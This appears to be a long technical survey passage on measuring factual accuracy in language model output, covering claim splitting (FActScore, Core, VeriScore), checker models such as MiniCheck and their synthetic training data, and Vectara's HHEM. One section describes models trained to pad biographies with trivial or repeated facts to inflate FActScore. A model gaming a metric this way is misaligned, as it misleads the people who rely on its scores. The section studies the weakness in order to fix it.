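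Wanner and colleagues propose testing the splitter separately. Their measure, DecompScore, checks each fact against the sentence it came from and counts the supported facts per biography. Their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's. Its examples follow Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one thing a property or relates two things. However, DecompScore rewards a splitter for stating the same thing twice. They also recommend discarding any fact that doesn't follow from its sentence, which seems more useful because it removes facts the splitter added, whatever their size. With FActScore's prompt, this filter raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%.

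### Padding with trivial or repeated facts

FActScore gives "Biden is a human" as much credit as a claim about a date or an office, and gives that credit again each time a text repeats the statement in other words. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, from 2019, to exploit this. One version of each model wrote biographies full of obvious facts, and another kept repeating easy facts.

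| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 gained little from repetition, probably because a model has to know something about a person before it can repeat it.

Core, the proposed remedy, is a filter between the splitter and the checker. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". An entailment model then estimates how likely each fact c is, given those statements, and the filter assigns it the weight

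w(c) = −log P(c | obvious statements)

A fact with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 5% gets 3.0. Core then selects the facts that give the highest total weight, provided that no selected fact entails another. Given "Michael Collins was a pilot", "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot" and a third version that adds Apollo 11 and the year 1969, it keeps only the third. This stops a model from getting credit three times for one piece of knowledge, but if the year is wrong, the model gets no credit for the correct parts of the statement.

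Jiang and colleagues showed that Core resists padding, but they had no human scores to test whether its scores are more accurate. Core may be unnecessary for ordinary biographies. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied it to the biographies from the FActScore study. It cut the number of facts per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, but the average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Padding is mainly a danger when a developer trains a model to raise its score, because the training may reward empty sentences.

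### Facts that lose their context

The claim "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" is hard to check without knowing which sitcom it refers to. FActScore's checker accepted this claim from one biography, but rejected it when the sitcom was identified as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not star. Pronouns also misled the checker, even though its prompt names the subject of the biography. It rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim with Susan Sarandon's name in place of "She".

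In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o mini decontextualize every fact, rewriting it to make sense on its own. The average score rose from 33.0% to 46.0%. In a second version of the experiment, about 16% of the verdicts changed from unsupported to supported and 3% changed the other way. Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved a pronoun. Part of the rise may come from how the masked-word check works, rather than from clearer facts. A person's name is easy to predict from that person's Wikipedia page, so adding it could lift a fact's average over the cut-off.

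Rewriting also introduces errors. The claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera "began his wrestling career" is true, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's real name, and the checker rejected it. DnDScore is meant to avoid this by giving the checker both versions and instructing it to judge the short claim, using the long one only as context. It accepted the claim about Guerrera and rejected the one about Perry.

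The average score for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how Wanner and colleagues combined splitting, rewriting and checking. The highest score came from rewriting sentences before splitting them, which can repeat the same background in many facts. Core, which removes duplicate facts, still left several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" for one biography of Dr. Dre. These facts have no human labels, so it is impossible to tell which score is most accurate.

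*MiniCheck* reports a test of rewriting claims on data with human labels. GPT-4 rewrote the claims that needed context, which made up between 11% and 57% of the claims in each of seven datasets. This didn't help any of the checkers. GPT-4's balanced accuracy stayed at 75.3%, and that of MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the small MiniCheck models, fell by 0.6 points. A likely reason is that the document already makes clear who a pronoun like "she" refers to. A search engine has no such document, and the MiniCheck researchers still consider rewriting important for finding evidence.

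### Opinions and advice

Outside biographies, answers often include statements that nobody can check. One explanation of plant pigments compares betacyanin to a superhero's cape. The comparison is neither true nor false, but FActScore still checks it. If an answer contains 12 supported facts, 4 unsupported ones and 4 opinions for which the checker finds no support, it scores 12/20, or 60%, with the opinions counted and 12/16, or 75%, without them.

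*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details that identify it. The splitter skips advice, fiction and opinions. It works on one sentence at a time but also takes in up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. In text written by GPT-4, it found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

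VeriScore's claims are also larger than FActScore's facts. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim, and it counts as supported only if search results support the founder, the year and the place. Some statements would lose their meaning if split further, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. But it is harder to find evidence for a long claim, and one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, as in the coarse split of the Babbage sentence.

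Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method that also checks facts through web search, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They complained that SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number" and split one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping facts. The setup favored VeriScore, though, because Song and colleagues had asked the annotators to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and had turned off SAFE's relevance filter to save money. The result shows that VeriScore succeeds in leaving out opinions, but not that its scores are closer to human ones.

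VeriScore is still used, partly because it suits texts other than biographies. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

### Whether splitting helps the checker

FActScore has to split text because it counts facts. A checker that only needs a verdict on a sentence could read the sentence whole, and *MiniCheck* tests whether splitting improves that verdict. The researchers split the claims in LLM-AggreFact, typically into two to four facts each, and accepted a claim only if the checker accepted every fact. One of the ten datasets already consisted of atomic facts, so they left it as it was. Average balanced accuracy changed as follows:

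| Checker | Whole claims | Split claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| SummaC, basic version | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |

Splitting also multiplied running time and cost by two to four. The researchers advise against it until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. They add that it may still be necessary for retrieval, since a search for one fact can find a page that a search for the whole sentence would miss. Splitting also shows a reader which part of a sentence is wrong.

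The results are mixed because splitting has two opposite effects. An unsupported detail is easier to detect on its own, but each additional fact is another chance for the checker to reject a supported claim by mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly reject about 14% of supported claims that contain three facts (1 − 0.95³). MiniCheck-FT5 has less to gain from splitting than most checkers because it was already trained to check several facts in one sentence.

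Other studies have found that splitting helps. The MiniCheck researchers acknowledge that their result contradicts earlier work, including that of Kamoi and colleagues (2023), who created WiCE. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether comments in peer reviews describe the reviewed paper correctly, reports a much larger gain. GPT-5.5 rewrites each comment as one to six explicit statements without seeing the paper. Jev, a cheap model, then estimates the probability that each statement is true of the paper, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong comment scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 50%.

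On reviews of language-processing papers, Jev scored 49.9% with whole comments and 63.0% with comments split into separate statements. The higher score is about the same as GPT-5.5's when it read the comment and the paper together (63.2%). Splitting didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored 62.7% when it checked the separate statements, and it lowered the score of MiniCheck-7B, a larger MiniCheck model, from 59.5% to 54.0%.

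The complexity of the claims explains much of the difference between the two studies. The claims in LLM-AggreFact are mostly single sentences that state their facts directly, while review comments often imply them. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper reports no such test, and a simple checker can't check that until someone states it explicitly. Strong models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 can apparently work out the implied claim by themselves, which would explain why they gained almost nothing from splitting in either study.

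MiniCheck-7B's loss is consistent with false rejections adding up across the statements in a comment. Excluding statements that something is missing from the paper, it gave 25.5% of statements a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. At these rates, if the verdicts were independent, 59% of comments with three statements would have at least one below 0.3 with MiniCheck-7B, compared with 30% with Jev.

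### Claims that the writer never made

Better language models have not eliminated splitting errors. In the PremiseCheck study, three annotators traced 164 of the system's failures to their causes. Of these, 85 were false alarms, meaning correct comments with very low scores. The splitter caused 40 of the false alarms:

| What the splitter did | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Added a claim that the reviewer had not made | 21 |
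| Referred to the wrong object | 12 |
| Produced a statement that depended on a vague word of quantity | 7 |

In one case, a reviewer mentioned a "paper", probably meaning someone else's. GPT-5.5 changed this to "the paper", and Jev correctly found that the paper under review contained nothing of the kind. The splitter also caused 19 of the 79 missed errors by leaving out or weakening the wrong statement. A checker can therefore judge every statement correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on what a person wrote. Song and colleagues drew this sample from the system's failures, so the counts do not measure how often GPT-5.5 splits a comment badly.

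The wording of the splitting prompt also affects the score. On reviews of machine-learning papers, the AUROC was 68.7% when the prompt told GPT-5.5 to list only what the reviewer had asserted or directly presupposed, and 60.8% when the prompt was more permissive. The test had only 216 comments, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Splitting only the complicated sentences

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid splitting sentences where they can. Their program draws a graph of the people, places and things in a sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is compact, a language model judges the whole sentence. If the graph falls into separate pieces or contains a long chain, the model judges each connection, with the full sentence as context. When the model finds too little evidence for some connections, the program combines them into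 a new claim and searches for evidence again.

This is hard to compare with other methods because each one skips different sentences, and a method can look accurate by skipping the hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared three methods on the 2,468 sentences on which all three gave a verdict. The third, FastFact, is a cheaper system that splits text into claims and searches the web less often.

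| Method | Balanced accuracy, two labels | Balanced accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

The difference between ElementCheck and VeriScore was not statistically significant with two labels, supported and unsupported. ElementCheck did better with three labels, which also distinguish a contradicted sentence from one without enough evidence. Splitting every sentence therefore brought no measurable benefit for the two-label verdict that FActScore and MiniCheck give.

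ElementCheck's accuracy depended little on which sentences it split. When the researchers fixed the share of split sentences at 37%, selecting them by the graph was less than one point better than selecting them at random. The second round of searching and checking mattered much more. In a version without the graph rule, adding it raised two-label balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%, while doubling the number of results in the first search did not help. The second round also judges smaller claims, so the extra search may not explain the whole gain, but the result supports the MiniCheck researchers' view that splitting is more useful for finding evidence than for judging it.

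## How MiniCheck learns to judge a sentence against a document

MiniCheck leaves splitting and searching to other programs and does only the comparison itself. In *MiniCheck*, Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett describe three small models, each of which reads one document D and one claim c, normally a sentence, and produces a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means that the document supports the claim. With several documents, the claim keeps its highest score:

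score(c) = max [ M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), … ]

If three search results give a claim scores of 0.04, 0.91 and 0.12, its score is 0.91 and it counts as supported.

This comparison has to be cheap because a checker may repeat it 130 to 205 times for one FActScore biography. FActScore's own program makes fewer calls because it puts all the passages for a fact into one prompt, but it processes just as much text. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a post by the MiniCheck researchers, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

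A small model costs little to run, but even one sentence can be hard to check. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview about airlines' excuses, in which a speaker named Trippler accepts the weather as an excuse but not labor problems. According to a machine-written summary, some airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree." The interview supports three of the sentence's four atomic facts, but not the one that experts disagree about the weather. To catch the error, a checker has to treat weather and labor separately and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation.

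Earlier small checkers were weak at both skills, and Tang and colleagues found no training data for either. Standard entailment datasets lack claims this complicated, and most human-labeled collections of real model errors are meant only for testing. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers to real inputs, but even realistic inputs were scarce. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to construct training examples in two ways.

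### Writing documents to fit a claim

The first method, claim-to-document generation, starts from about 400 Wikipedia sentences that cite web pages. One of them says that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits this sentence into two atomic facts, one about the caravan and one about the stadium's capacity.

For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that support it only in combination. Judging by the finished documents, the pair for the stadium's capacity was roughly "The stadium used to hold 1,500 people" and "Renovations have doubled its capacity." Together they imply a capacity of 3,000. The pair for the caravan gives its size in one sentence and the location of its camp in the other.

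Next, GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that includes all four sentences. It is instructed not to add conclusions, so the number 3,000 never appears, but the article still supports the claim. To produce an article that doesn't support it, GPT-4 writes another version from only three of the sentences. Without the one about the renovations, for example, readers learn only that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people.

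Removing a sentence often doesn't remove the support, because the rest of the article may still imply the fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the fact follows from the remaining sentence of its pair and the claim's other facts. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only these few lines, not the whole article, because it is more accurate on short texts. They discarded the 53% of shortened articles that still supported the claim. The earlier steps failed much less often: 6% of the final sentence pairs did not support their fact, and 5% of the full articles failed GPT-4's check that they contained every sentence.

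Finally, the method pairs each article with shorter versions of the claim. GPT-3.5 merges every possible selection of facts into a sentence, so a claim with n facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 versions, including the full claim. That makes three for the Tijuana sentence and 15 for a sentence with four facts. A version is unsupported if it includes the fact whose sentence is missing from the article. For the Tijuana claim, the labels are:

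| Information missing from the article | Full claim | Caravan only | Capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Size of the caravan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Renovation | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Earlier capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

The four articles are about the same events and use similar words, but six of the twelve labels are "supported" and six are "unsupported". A model that accepts any claim on the right topic would be wrong six times, and one that checks only the fact about the caravan would wrongly accept the full claim in the last two rows. Looking for the number 3,000 doesn't help, since none of the articles contains it. Unless it memorizes the answers, a model can get all twelve right only by checking every fact in the claim and combining sentences where necessary.

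### Deleting sentences from real news

GPT-4's articles may differ from the documents a checker is used on in practice, so the second method, document-to-claim generation, starts with human-written text. Tang and colleagues collected about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each and split each into three chunks. GPT-4 summarized every chunk in one sentence of at most 15 words. The researchers assumed these summaries were accurate, since language models rarely make mistakes with such short passages.

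GPT-3.5 splits each summary into facts and merges them into shorter claims, as in the first method. The program then makes one copy of the chunk for each sentence, with that sentence deleted, and GPT-4 labels whether each copy still supports each fact. A claim counts as supported only if GPT-4 labels all its facts as supported. A chunk with eight sentences and a summary with three facts therefore require 24 labels.

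According to one summary about the 2023 Hollywood strikes, delays and postponements had ruined hopes for the 2024 box office, at a possible cost of $500 million. That total isn't in the chunk, which gives losses of perhaps $400 million from three big films and $100 million or more from smaller ones. A reader has to add the two amounts and can't confirm the total if either is missing.

GPT-4 also compares each summary with the article's other two chunks. These comparisons are harder because GPT-4 did not write the summary from those chunks. In the box-office example, the first chunk estimates the cost to theaters at $400 million to $600 million. The training data labels the claim as supported by that chunk, although a strict reader might object that the chunk contains little about hopes for 2024.

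Each method produced about 7,000 pairs of documents and claims:

| | Claim-to-document | Document-to-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 400 Wikipedia sentences | About 300 news articles |
| Writer of the documents | GPT-4 | People |
| Different claims | 2,004 | 1,392 |
| Different documents | 1,188 | 4,967 |
| Average document | 189 words | 164 words |
| Average claim | 19 words | 12 words |
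| Unsupported claims | 42% | 65% |

### How accurate the labels are

Many of these labels are wrong. Three of the researchers judged 40 random pairs from each dataset without seeing the automatic labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels were 80% accurate for claim-to-document data and 78% for document-to-claim data when compared with these final decisions. Individually, the researchers averaged 85% and 88%, but they had an advantage because they helped make the final decisions. With only 40 pairs from each dataset, the true accuracy of the automatic labels could easily be ten points higher or lower.

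Some of the disagreements were about how much a reader may assume. According to one claim, a woman had lived with James Ballard and later married him in Spean Bridge, a village in Scotland. The article mentioned only that the couple lived there after the marriage, so a reader could reasonably guess that the wedding took place there but couldn't confirm it from the article.

Training can still work when some labels are wrong, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But if GPT-4 makes the same mistake consistently, such as labeling reasonable guesses as supported, a model trained on its labels will probably make that mistake too.

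### The three models

Tang and colleagues trained three existing language models on this data:

| Version | Starting model | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-RBTA | AlignScore, which is based on RoBERTa | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | DeBERTa | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 from ANLI |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Flan-T5 | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 from ANLI |

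ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is an entailment dataset from 2020. The researchers used only the examples that had fooled entailment models while the dataset was being built, and found that adding more did not help.

All three models learned first from everything except the document-to-claim data, and then from that data alone, which worked better than mixing all the examples together. The researchers suspect that finishing with real news articles keeps the models from getting too used to GPT-4's writing.

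Flan-T5 generates text, so MiniCheck-FT5's score is the probability that its answer is "1", meaning supported. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa versions have an added output layer that classifies each claim as supported or unsupported. For all three, the program splits long documents at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 500 words for MiniCheck-FT5 and 400 tokens for the other two, scores the claim against each chunk, and keeps the highest score.

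### What the synthetic data adds

To find out how much each kind of data contributes, Tang and colleagues retrained MiniCheck-FT5 without it and tested the result on LLM-AggreFact:

| Training data | Average balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 74.7% |
| Without claim-to-document data | 72.7% |
| Without document-to-claim data | 71.5% |
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% |

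Either synthetic dataset alone provides most of the improvement, and using both does slightly better. The same Flan-T5 model reached only 61.4% when it was trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples instead of the synthetic data.

However, more than half of the gap in the last row comes from the threshold rather than from the model's ability to tell claims apart. When the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, the model trained only on ANLI examples rose to 69.1%, while the full MiniCheck-FT5 rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. This reduced the gap from 14.8 points to 6.0. After training on synthetic data, 0.5 is close to the right threshold, whereas the model without it needs a different threshold for each kind of text. This is useful because most users have no labeled examples for tuning the threshold.

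AlignScore had already learned from 4.7 million examples, but training it on another 14,000 also raised its balanced accuracy, by 2.3 points with the fixed threshold and 1.5 points with tuned thresholds.

The researchers also tested whether the elaborate procedure was necessary. They made two simpler datasets of 7,000 examples each. For one, GPT-4 wrote an article to support a claim and then edited the article so that it no longer supported the claim. For the other, GPT-4 inserted small errors into correct summaries. The researchers trained models on these datasets and tested them on held-out examples from the full methods. The models did poorly, and the one trained on altered summaries did worse than guessing on claim-to-document examples.

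By contrast, a model trained on just one of the full methods beat all the earlier checkers tested on examples from the other method. Since GPT-4 helped label those examples too, the result partly measures agreement with GPT-4. The scores on LLM-AggreFact are better evidence, because people labeled that data.

### What a check costs

Checking the roughly 13,000 claims in the LLM-AggreFact test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4 in 2024:

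| Checker | Cost for the test set |
|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $165 |

GPT-4 costs about 0.8 cents per claim, more than 400 times as much as MiniCheck. MiniCheck is more accurate than earlier small checkers, but not much cheaper.

The $0.24 figure for MiniCheck-FT5 assumes 18 minutes on a graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour. A company that keeps a card running all day to check a few hundred claims would pay far more per claim. GPT-4 can also cost less than the table shows if several claims share a document. When Tang and colleagues asked it to judge all the sentences of a dialogue summary at once, the cost for two datasets fell from $16.70 to $6.72, with almost the same accuracy. This saving largely disappears when a search finds different evidence for each claim.

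### A version ten times larger

The public file history of Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* (2024) begins in August 2024. Tang and Durrett helped to develop this larger version with the company, which describes it in the documentation for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a longer name for the same model. It compares with MiniCheck-FT5 as follows:

| | MiniCheck-FT5 | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
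|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Flan-T5 | InternLM2.5-7B |
| Parameters | 770 million | 7.74 billion |
| Synthetic examples | 14,000, mostly by GPT-4 | 14,000 by Llama 3.1 405B |
| ANLI examples | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Longest text it reads at once | About 500 words | 32,000 tokens |

The "Llama-3.1" in the longer name refers to the model that generated the training data, not the model that does the checking. The checker takes a document and a claim and outputs "Yes" or "No", and the program can also report a probability. For a document about students meeting in a library to study for their final exams, it gives a probability of 0.98 to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and 0.01 to the claim that they are on vacation.

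The longer input is probably the most useful change. Most reports and articles fit within the 32,000-token limit, so the program rarely has to split a document and risk separating two sentences that support a claim only when read together. The larger size need not make checking slow. Using software that speeds up large language models, Bespoke Labs measured more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card, the same speed it reports for MiniCheck-FT5. The program can also keep a document in memory while it checks several claims against it.

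Bespoke Labs attributes much of the improvement in accuracy to its selection of training data and less to the model's size. It keeps that selection secret, and its documentation includes no test that separates the effect of the data from the effect of size. The starting model and the generator of the synthetic data also changed at the same time. The company states that it chose its sources independently of LLM-AggreFact and did not use the kinds of error found there.

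The model judges one sentence at a time. Bespoke Labs' *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that. What does it all mean?* suggests scoring a whole response by either averaging the sentences' probabilities of being supported or counting the unsupported sentences. The count is safer when a single error matters. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.01, the average is still a high 0.88, even though one sentence is almost certainly unsupported.

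### Claims that need several steps

MiniCheck's training claims are simpler than many of the claims it has to check. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, used GPT-4o to draw a network of the people, places and things in each document, then counted the connected links that a reader needs to confirm a claim. They compared MiniCheck's document-to-claim data with sentences that language models had written in three tasks:

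| Source of the claims | One link | Three or more links |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck's document-to-claim data | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Answers to questions | 51.1% | 16.1% |
| News summaries | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| Descriptions of structured data | 42.6% | 25.2% |

The difference is probably due in part to merging every selection of facts, which produces many single-fact claims. The comparison also leaves out the claim-to-document data, where claims are longer and it takes two sentences to support each fact. MiniCheck's training as a whole is therefore probably less one-sided than it appears in the table.

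Lei and colleagues added harder examples to MiniCheck's training data. They select a chain of three or four links from a document's network, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. GPT-4o then removes one link from the document to create the unsupported version. The removal determines the label, so the method doesn't need the many language model verdicts that sentence-by-sentence deletion requires. But the label is correct only if the edited document no longer supports the claim. In MiniCheck's claim-to-document data, more than half of the articles with a missing sentence still supported the claim.

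ClearCheck, the checker introduced in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), also learned from claims that require several steps of reasoning. The paper reports large gains on two datasets that need this kind of reasoning after 25,200 such examples were added to ANLI.

### Other limits

The rule that one document must support the entire claim fails when the evidence is spread across several documents. If one page gives an author's birthplace and another gives the year of birth, neither supports a sentence that contains both. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents into one text, which is easier with the larger model because it accepts 32,000 tokens. Their datasets rarely test whether a checker can combine distant pieces of evidence, so doing well on them is little evidence that a checker can handle long or scattered material.

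The three original models were trained only on English data. Flan-T5 had earlier been trained on other languages too, but the researchers knew of no human-labeled collection of model errors in another language to test it on. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) still describes most benchmarks and detection methods as focused on English. It presents detectors trained for 30 European languages, which mark individual unsupported words, whereas MiniCheck gives one verdict for the whole sentence.

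That verdict comes without an explanation. If MiniCheck rejects the Tijuana claim, a user can't tell whether the problem is the caravan or the capacity. Splitting the claim would show this, at some cost in accuracy. Researchers have since tried to build explanations into the checker:

- ClearCheck can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first.
- *InFi-Check* (2026) links each sentence of a claim to the sentences in the source that support it. Its training data also contains nine altered versions of each correct claim, each with a different type of error.
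- *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a checker with one billion parameters that writes its reasoning before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the human labels in the source data, and the researchers trained only on examples where the two agreed. This avoids explanations that argue for the wrong answer, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases.

A written explanation is easier to check than a bare score, but it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

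Specialized subjects may require more training. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a version of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck trained further on synthetic financial claims to detect subtle errors in numbers. Two other language models checked the labels, so this version, like the original, depends on the judgment of larger models.

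## How HHEM scores a whole response and ranks language models

Unlike FActScore and MiniCheck, HHEM gives a whole response a single score, regardless of length. Vectara uses these scores to rank language models.

### From two texts to one score

The input is a pair of texts: the source, which Vectara calls the premise, and the response, which it calls the hypothesis. In the downloadable version, HHEM-2.1-Open, a fixed template joins the two under the question "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" The model processes the joined text and produces two numbers, h for "hallucinated" and c for "consistent". Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a conversion of the model to another file format, gives the last step:

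score = eᶜ / (eʰ + eᶜ)

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If c is larger by 2, the score is 0.88. A score below 0.5 means "hallucinated" is the more likely label.

The score depends on the order of the two texts, as in the example about California and the United States, and on the order of words within each text. An article on the first leaderboard mentioned that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, and a language model's summary made Pacquiao the fan. One of Vectara's examples is a shortened version of this error. With "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" as the source, the open model gives "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" a score of 0.05, although the two sentences contain the same words.

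The commercial service accepts several source texts for one response. According to Vectara's *Evaluate Factual Consistency API Definition*, it returns one score for how well the response matches them overall. MiniCheck instead scores each document separately.

Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, the documentation for the commercial model, interprets a score of 0.40 as a 40% chance that the response contains no hallucination, however minor, and not as the share of the response that the source supports. A ten-sentence response with one obviously invented sentence should therefore score close to 0, even if the source supports the other nine.

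### What changed between versions

| Version | Announced | Built on | Input limit | Languages | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | November 2023 | DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | 512 tokens for both texts together | English | Free download |
| 2.0 | April 2024 | Not published | No fixed limit | English, French, German | Vectara's service |
| 2.1 | Later in 2024 | Not published | No fixed limit | Not listed separately | Vectara's service |
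| 2.1-Open | With 2.1 | Flan-T5, about 110 million parameters | No fixed limit | English | Free download |
| 2.3 | After 2.1 | "A more advanced model", not named | No fixed limit | 11 | Vectara's service |

A version 2.2 also exists, but Vectara's documentation says little more about it than that it is the service's default.

The 512-token limit seriously restricted a tool meant to check summaries. A quarter of the articles on the first leaderboard had more than 424 words, or about 550 tokens, so they exceeded the limit even before the summary was added. Version 1.0 could also miss obvious additions in short texts. It gave a score of 0.98 to the *Boyhood* summary with the unsupported director's credit. Vectara reports that version 2.1 lowered the score to 0.26.

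Version 2.0 introduced *calibration*, an adjustment that turns raw scores into probabilities. If the adjustment works, about 80 of every 100 responses that score 0.8 are free of hallucinations. Before calibration, most scores were close to 0 or 1, which Vectara's *HHEM v2* describes as a sign of overconfidence. Vectara calibrated the model on human labels from AggreFact, which contains summaries by older language models, and RAGTruth, which contains responses by six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The probabilities may be less accurate for very different text, such as contracts or computer code.

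Vectara has become more secretive about HHEM's training data. For version 1.0, it lists standard entailment data followed by three datasets: FEVER and VitaminC, which pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. For version 2.0, the company said only that it had excluded RAGTruth and any text generated by other large language models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which Vectara employees wrote with university researchers, calls the training details confidential but discloses that 2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set, among others. For version 2.3, Vectara names neither the training data nor the underlying model.

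The open model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Its file is 439 MB, and a modern processor can check 2,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds. The model is free for commercial use.

### Vectara's tests against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Almost all the published evidence comparing HHEM's versions comes from Vectara itself. When it released 2.1-Open, the company compared it with version 1.0 and with two general language models that it had prompted to act as judges. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each:

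| Checker | AggreFact, newest summaries | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 62.6% | 74.1% |

The "newest" AggreFact summaries come from T5, BART and Pegasus, which are all older than ChatGPT. Version 1.0 did best on these but was close to guessing on text from later models. (Vectara also lists an F1 of 90.47% for version 1.0 on AggreFact. This must be a mistake, because the precision and recall next to it give 69%.)

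HHEM-2.1-Open's lead over GPT-4 is small. Vectara's percentages for the RAGTruth summaries correspond to 204 summaries with hallucinations and 696 without. HHEM-2.1-Open correctly flagged 65 of the 204 and wrongly flagged 21 of the 696, while GPT-4 correctly flagged 55 and wrongly flagged 12. Both missed more than two-thirds of the hallucinated summaries. HHEM also had the advantage that it was trained on other examples from RAGTruth, while GPT-4 received no examples in its prompt.

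GPT-4's results also depended heavily on who measured them. Vectara found that GPT-4 caught 27% of the hallucinated summaries with a precision of 82%, whereas the RAGTruth researchers had reported that it caught 82.2% with a precision of 46.9%. If both teams used the same 900 summaries, GPT-4's balanced accuracy would be about 77% by the researchers' figures, far above HHEM's 64.4%. Vectara suspects that OpenAI's updates to the model caused the difference and argues that this makes language models unreliable as judges. That complaint is reasonable, but it also means that HHEM may not outperform a different version of GPT-4. Vectara had also earlier listed GPT-4 at 80% on AggreFact, better than either HHEM in the table.

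Vectara reports that the commercial version 2.1 has an F1 on RAGTruth more than 30% higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. The only competitor to do better was RAGAS, which splits a response into claims and has a language model check each one, and it did so only when it used GPT-4. RAGAS could take 35 seconds to check a response against 4,096 tokens of source text, compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM on a consumer graphics card. Speed is probably a stronger argument for HHEM than accuracy, because 35 seconds is too long for an application that checks every answer before showing it to a user.

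### The open and commercial models

Vectara later compared 2.1-Open with the commercial 2.3 on sources of different lengths. On RAGTruth, version 2.3 detected at least 75.8% of hallucinated summaries in every length group, while the open model never detected more than 37.7%. The open model's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.64 in every group, high enough to be accepted, and the median for 2.3 was at most 0.06.

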